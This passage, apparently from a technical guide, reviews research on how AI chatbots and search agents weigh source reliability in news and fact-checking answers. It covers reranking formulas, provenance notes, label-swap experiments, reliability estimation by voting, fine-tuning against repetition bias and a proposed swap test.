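Later tests used more ordinary news questions. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and sourcing was the most common cause. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, and 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem of some kind. Only the BBC's part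 of the test allows a like-for-like comparison over time, because the BBC had run it once before. Its share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

The 2026 results depend heavily on the questions asked. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so many of the failures must have involved only bias or sourcing.

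By contrast, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that four of six chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published that day. The best systems scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to answer in their own words. More than 70% of errors came from failing to find the right page. Once a model had a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer, though this is easier for a single fact than for a long report that draws on many pages.

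All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Those pages often covered the right event but gave different details from the local report, so an answer could match its citation and still be wrong.

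## Making source reliability count and testing whether it does

When an agent answers a Hindi news question from English Wikipedia, its search may have returned no Hindi newspaper. Or the search may have returned one, but the agent left the paper's name out of its notes, or recorded the name and gave it no weight. These faults need different fixes, and a builder can address them in the order they arise during the search.

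### Choosing and reordering the results

A builder choosing a search tool needs a way to measure the quality of the pages it leads to. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 100 queries on 12 systems: eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google. They scored 3,996 pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the content (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality). The other five are freshness, a clear layout, a named and qualified author, an identifiable owner and the reputation of the domain. The total score is out of 100, and each content criterion counts one and a half times as much as each of the others.

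GPT-5 came first with 89.1. Its pages were slightly less relevant than Google's top five, but they scored higher on every other criterion, most of all on having an identifiable owner (4.79 against 3.88). Grok 4.1 Fast followed with 83.4, and the other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8. The order of those ten probably means little, because a language model gave the scores, and on 45 test pages it differed from human graders by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the criterion.

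To separate the search tool's effect from the model's, the researchers gave two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 Gensee and Tavily, the best and worst of the three AI search tools.

| Model and tool | Published total | Total by the main ranking's formula | Reputation of domains (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 | 4.25 |
| Without reasoning, Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 | 4.46 |
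| With reasoning, Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 | 4.66 |
| With reasoning, Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 | 4.39 |

The non-reasoning model with Gensee scored highest, but its lead of 0.2 points is too small to support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that a good search tool can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The published totals also don't follow the formula behind the main ranking, and applying that formula to the eight published scores reverses the order of the top two. Gensee does some reasoning while it searches, so even the non-reasoning model had help from reasoning. One author works for the company that makes Gensee.

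The better tool clearly helped the non-reasoning model. For a laptop query with several requirements, Tavily returned pages that each covered only one of them, and the non-reasoning model used those pages as they were. The reasoning model detected the gap and searched again. It also drew on the most reputable domains of the four combinations of model and tool, so for the narrower task of finding good publishers, reasoning seems to have helped at least as much as the tool.

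A builder who can't change the tool can still reorder its results before the model reads them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

They set $\lambda$ by hand, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for a blog and 0.35 for an unknown source. Suppose the recipe blog scores 0.80 for how well it matches the rice question and the food agency scores 0.60. Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives the blog 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the agency 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the agency ranks higher.

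In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, this raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The relevance labels did not depend on source type, so the gain may partly reflect which documents were in this small collection. The share of documents with deliberately false claims in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions.

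Multiplying the scores takes almost no computation, but someone has to label the sources correctly. False documents with forged labels were harder to move down the ranking. If the system fails to recognise a real food agency, the agency gets the 0.35 given to unknown sources and ends up with a score of 0.21, about half the blog's.

### Keeping the publisher and date in the notes

The search results that Yu and colleagues define have no field for publisher or date, so the harness must extract both and store them separately. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, advises doing this when the agent first writes a note, because otherwise later checks can examine only the note's wording, not the evidence behind it. The recommended fields include the source type, the time, the supporting evidence, the agent's confidence and any later changes. The survey also recommends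 that notes distinguish what the agent read from what it inferred.

SCEPTER, a system that turns biomedical papers into recommendations, applies this strictly. According to *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), every claim keeps its paper's title, year, journal and study design while the system weighs claims, merges duplicates and looks for contradictions. SCEPTER discards any recommendation $r$ that it can't trace to a claim $e$ and a publication $p$:

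$$r \leftarrow e \leftarrow p$$

A web agent could follow the same rule and leave "one day" out of its answer unless it could still trace the note to the agency's page. When SCEPTER merges duplicate claims, it keeps the records of all the papers they came from. A web agent would have to check such a list for copies before counting its sources as independent support.

The extra fields take up space in the model's context at every step. They probably don't crowd out much else, since models in the memory experiment by Zhan and colleagues recorded almost as many claims when told to keep track of who made each one. The larger problem is that a model can fail to use a publisher's name even when it is in the context.

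### Asking the model to rate each source

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four prompts on the task in which a news site contradicts the model's first answer.

| Prompt | What it tells the model to do | Effect compared with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Think step by step before answering | Improved two measures related to truth |
| Reliable | Rate the site from 0 to 1, then change the answer a lot, moderately or minimally to match | Improved source discernment |
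| Bayesian | Treat the first answer as a prior belief and the site's reliability as the strength of new evidence | Improved source discernment but lowered truth discernment |
| Defense | Decide whether the first answer was correct and, if so, keep it | Preserved more correct answers |

The Reliable prompt raised source discernment from 0.03 overall to about 0.09, which is still tiny. The Bayesian prompt made models change their answers too readily, so they abandoned more correct answers. A builder who measured only source discernment would miss this problem.

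The Reliable prompt makes a model state its rating of a site, which also helps show whether the problem is in the ratings or in how the model uses them. Both were weak. The models' ratings matched the experts' only moderately (0.41), and the models only partly applied their own ratings. The correlation between a model's rating of a site and the size of the change it made was 0.46, where the maximum is 1. Supplying expert ratings would fix the inaccurate ratings, but the model would still have to apply them.

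The 0.46 is a slight underestimate. Like source discernment, the measure uses the raw size of each change, so even a model that followed its ratings perfectly would score below 1.

Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between how models rate sources and how they use them. They asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of pair, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting claims. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the stated preference went in the same direction as the choices but was stronger. In 38, it went significantly in the opposite direction. Builders therefore shouldn't assume that a model that rates sources sensibly when asked will apply those ratings when claims conflict.

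### What a reliability label should change

A harness can print a reliability rating beside each result instead of asking the model for one. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how models respond to such labels. Each model read a claim with several pieces of evidence, each labelled HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It gave a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), reported its confidence and indicated whether it needed to search further. The researchers then swapped the HIGH and LOW labels without changing the texts or site names.

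The models' confidence fell when the labels got worse and rose when they improved, in 49 of 50 comparisons. Their requests for more evidence moved in the opposite direction just as consistently. But the verdicts changed too, in 4% to 23% of confident cases for the Qwen3 models and in up to half for Veri-R1, a model trained for fact-checking. For one claim about social distancing at a funeral, raising the label of a Facebook post from LOW to HIGH changed the verdict from supported to refuted, while confidence stayed at 0.95.

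Su and colleagues treat every such change as a fault. They think the text should decide the verdict and the label should affect only the confidence and the search, because labels can be wrong, out of date or forged. This is persuasive when all the sources are downgraded together, since that is not evidence for the opposite verdict. It is much less persuasive for the rice question, where two short texts disagree and neither contains anything that shows which is right. If the label can't influence the verdict, the agent can only guess or abstain.

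Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible. They count reversals separately from switches to or from "not enough information", which made up most of the changes. Stating their rule in the prompt raised the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of that 20.0% were abstentions. The prompt also advised models to ask for more evidence when they had only low-trust sources, so the models were partly following that advice.

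### Weighting claims by estimated reliability

A system can also estimate reliability without human ratings, by checking sources against each other. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this before the system answers any user's question:

1. Put a set of fact-checking questions to each source separately, so that the model answers from that source's documents alone.
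2. Give all $N$ sources the same weight and take the answer with the most total weight on each question.
3. Estimate each source's reliability $\hat{w}_i$ as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions it couldn't answer.
4. Turn this into a new weight, $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, and repeat the vote until the weights settle.

When a user asks something, the system again collects an answer $\hat{y}_i$ from each source and picks the answer $u$ with the greatest weight behind it:

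$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_u \sum_i v_i\, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = u)$$

One test question asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three had no answer. Two with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with an estimated reliability of 0.89 gave November 2017, which was correct. An unweighted vote would choose 2018 by two to one. With weights based on these reliabilities, 2018 gets 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 gets 4.34.

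The researchers simulated these sources and filled them with true and false documents in known proportions. In a worst-case version with nine sources, simple majority voting broke down when more than four of them were mostly false, while the weighted vote still performed well. With 1,000 sources, asking every one took about 627,000 tokens per question. Asking only the four most reliable sources that had something relevant took about 5,400, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. When the system used the four most reliable sources whether or not they covered the question, accuracy was 68.9%.

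Hwang and colleagues then tried the method on two politicians and an account on X that shares breaking news. The method estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of their claims were true, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to fact-checks. This is encouraging, but the method searched Google News for evidence, which may have returned some of the fact-checks.

The method can fail when sources copy each other. Suppose three of five sources repeat the same false figures and the other two are accurate. The three win every vote in the first round, so their estimated reliability is 100% and their weight is 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. The accurate sources get 0% and a weight of −1, and further rounds only reinforce the mistake. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also estimates credibility from agreement, assuming that credible documents have similar meanings. The paper reports that this works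 even when much of the material is unreliable, but coordinated pages are harder to handle than scattered errors. Before estimating reliability from agreement, a system needs to check whether the sources share an origin.

Hwang and colleagues note other limits. Specialised subjects offer few sources to check against, and someone has to rerun the estimates as sources change. If a hacker takes over a reliable account, the account keeps its good rating until the next update.

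### Training models to use reliability

Early work turned to training because credibility labels in the prompt had little effect. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that even ChatGPT showed limited sensitivity to them, so the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples that included the labels and explanations of how to use them. Shapira and colleagues found that newer models respond more readily to a stated record of accuracy, so a label is worth trying before a builder pays for training.

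Schuster and colleagues used training for a narrower purpose, to stop repetition from overturning a model's source preferences. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B. One copy, the teacher $f_t$, stayed fixed and read two conflicting tables, each shown once ($C'_U$). The other, the student $f_s$, read the same tables and also a version in which one of them appeared twice ($C'_R$). Training minimised

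$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_R)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary inputs. The second makes it answer a repeated claim as the teacher would answer it without the repetition.

The researchers trained the student model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. They also added a prompt about credibility, but the prompt alone wasn't enough.

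| Government agency against | Effect of repetition, before and after (points) | Preference for the agency without repetition, before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

In the first row, repetition bias fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The method also worked on types of source that weren't used in training, but it was tested on only one small model, with exact copies of tables. The student also inherits the teacher's preferences, including any preference for popular newspapers over careful ones, so the training preserves the teacher's ranking of sources but doesn't improve it.

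Training can also unintentionally make a model rely on labels. After Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give correct verdicts, swapping the labels changed 15.0% of its confident verdicts, up from 10.5%, although the labels were not part of the reward. Every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the model could use the label as a shortcut, much like the invented shop names in Song and colleagues' work.

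Their remedy was to show the model each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels exchanged, keeping the same correct verdict. This reduced the changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings for a 4-billion-parameter model, but had no detectable effect on the larger model. The remedy also teaches the model to disregard labels when two sources conflict. A builder who wants the model to favor the food agency in such a conflict needs training examples in which the more reliable source is right more often.

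Rewarding the search itself could help. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* sets a standard that fails an agent if it mentions a disagreement without saying which source supports which position, or if it blends conflicting figures without flagging the conflict. When the sources agree, the agent's confidence must match the quality of the evidence, and weak pages must not dilute a strong consensus. Ashkinaze and colleagues have released about 280,000 questions that developers could use to train source discernment, but they tested only prompts.

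### A swap test

A builder can test any of these remedies by moving the same text from one source to another and checking whether the answer changes. The procedure below combines methods from the earlier experiments.

1. **Write the passages.** Pick a question whose answer the model can't know from memory, and write two passages that give different answers in similar detail. Remove bylines and anything else that identifies a publisher.
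2. **Hide the sources.** Run the agent with no names or addresses, to measure how far the wording alone decides the answer.
3. **Restore them.** Put the reliable source on the first passage and the unreliable one on the second.
4. **Swap them.** Exchange the names and addresses and leave the text alone.
5. **Repeat with fame and reliability opposed.** Use an obscure site with high expert ratings and a famous site with low ones.

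Each version should appear in both orders. If $x_1$ is the first passage's answer, the effect of the source is

$$E = P(x_1 \mid \text{reliable source on passage 1}) - P(x_1 \mid \text{unreliable source on passage 1})$$

An $E$ of zero means the two sources are interchangeable on this question. The next table gives invented numbers for the share of runs in which an agent answers "one day", with 100 runs in each cell.

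| Version | Food agency against recipe blog | Obscure reliable news site against famous unreliable one |
|---|---|---|
| Sources hidden | 55% | 55% |
| Reliable source on the "one day" passage | 80% | 40% |
| Reliable source on the "four days" passage | 35% | 68% |
| $E$ | +45 points | −28 points |

With 100 runs per version, the margin of error on each $E$ is about 13 points, so both effects are clear. The second comparison shows that the agent follows the famous site even when that site is less reliable. A builder who ran only the first comparison would conclude that the agent weighs sources well. The agent may have trusted the food agency because it is official or well known, without knowing how often it is right. Adding pairs of equally famous sites would show whether reliability has any effect of its own.

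The test needs many questions, because a hundred runs on one question reveal little about others. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated, in a power analysis, that distinguishing a 60% share from an even split takes about 200 data points.

Testing a complete agent takes more care than testing a prompt. The harness has to replay stored results and serve the altered version of any page the agent opens, or the agent will see the true publisher. The tester should also record answers that give both figures with their publishers, and count changes in confidence and further searches separately, because an agent that keeps its answer but looks for a second official page has still responded to the source.

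### Objections to reliability ratings

Someone has to decide which sites are reliable, and whoever does gains influence over what many people read. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is perfect for all contexts. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account of their situation.

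The rating systems behind the scores that Ashkinaze and colleagues used have different methods but gave broadly similar results for the same sites, so it's unlikely that one organisation's politics explain the scores. This agreement doesn't rule out a bias that all the raters share, so anyone building an agent should at least publish the ratings it uses and let people challenge them. Estimating reliability from agreement among sources avoids appointing a rater, but it lets whoever publishes the most pages decide what counts as reliable.

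A single score also ignores differences between subjects, but Ashkinaze and colleagues note that nobody has large-scale ratings by subject. Such ratings would require many more checked claims. If a source is right 80% of the time, checking 200 claims gives its reliability to within about 6 percentage points. Splitting those claims evenly across ten subjects leaves 20 for each, and the margin grows to about 18 points. For now, a rough rule based on source type and subject is more practical, such as preferring food agencies on food safety and statistical offices on population figures.

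Small and new sites have the most to lose. Hwang and colleagues object that ratings based on reputation don't suit obscure sources and may not reflect how accurate a source is. In the reranking scheme by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, an unknown source starts below a blog however careful it is. A fairer method starts each site at the average for its type and lets its own record gradually take over:

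$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + m\bar{r}}{n + m}$$

Here $k$ of the site's $n$ checked claims were right, $\bar{r}$ is the average accuracy for sites of its type, and $m$ sets how many checked claims that average counts as. If $\bar{r}$ is 60% and $m$ is 10, a site with no record starts at 60%. It rises to (9 + 6)/20 = 75% after 9 correct claims out of 10, and to 87% after 90 out of 100.

A generous starting point also benefits a fabricated site that appeared yesterday, because the formula can't distinguish it from an honest new site when neither has a record. The agent can treat a missing record as a reason to look for more evidence, which takes a search or two and doesn't count against a new site whose claim holds up.
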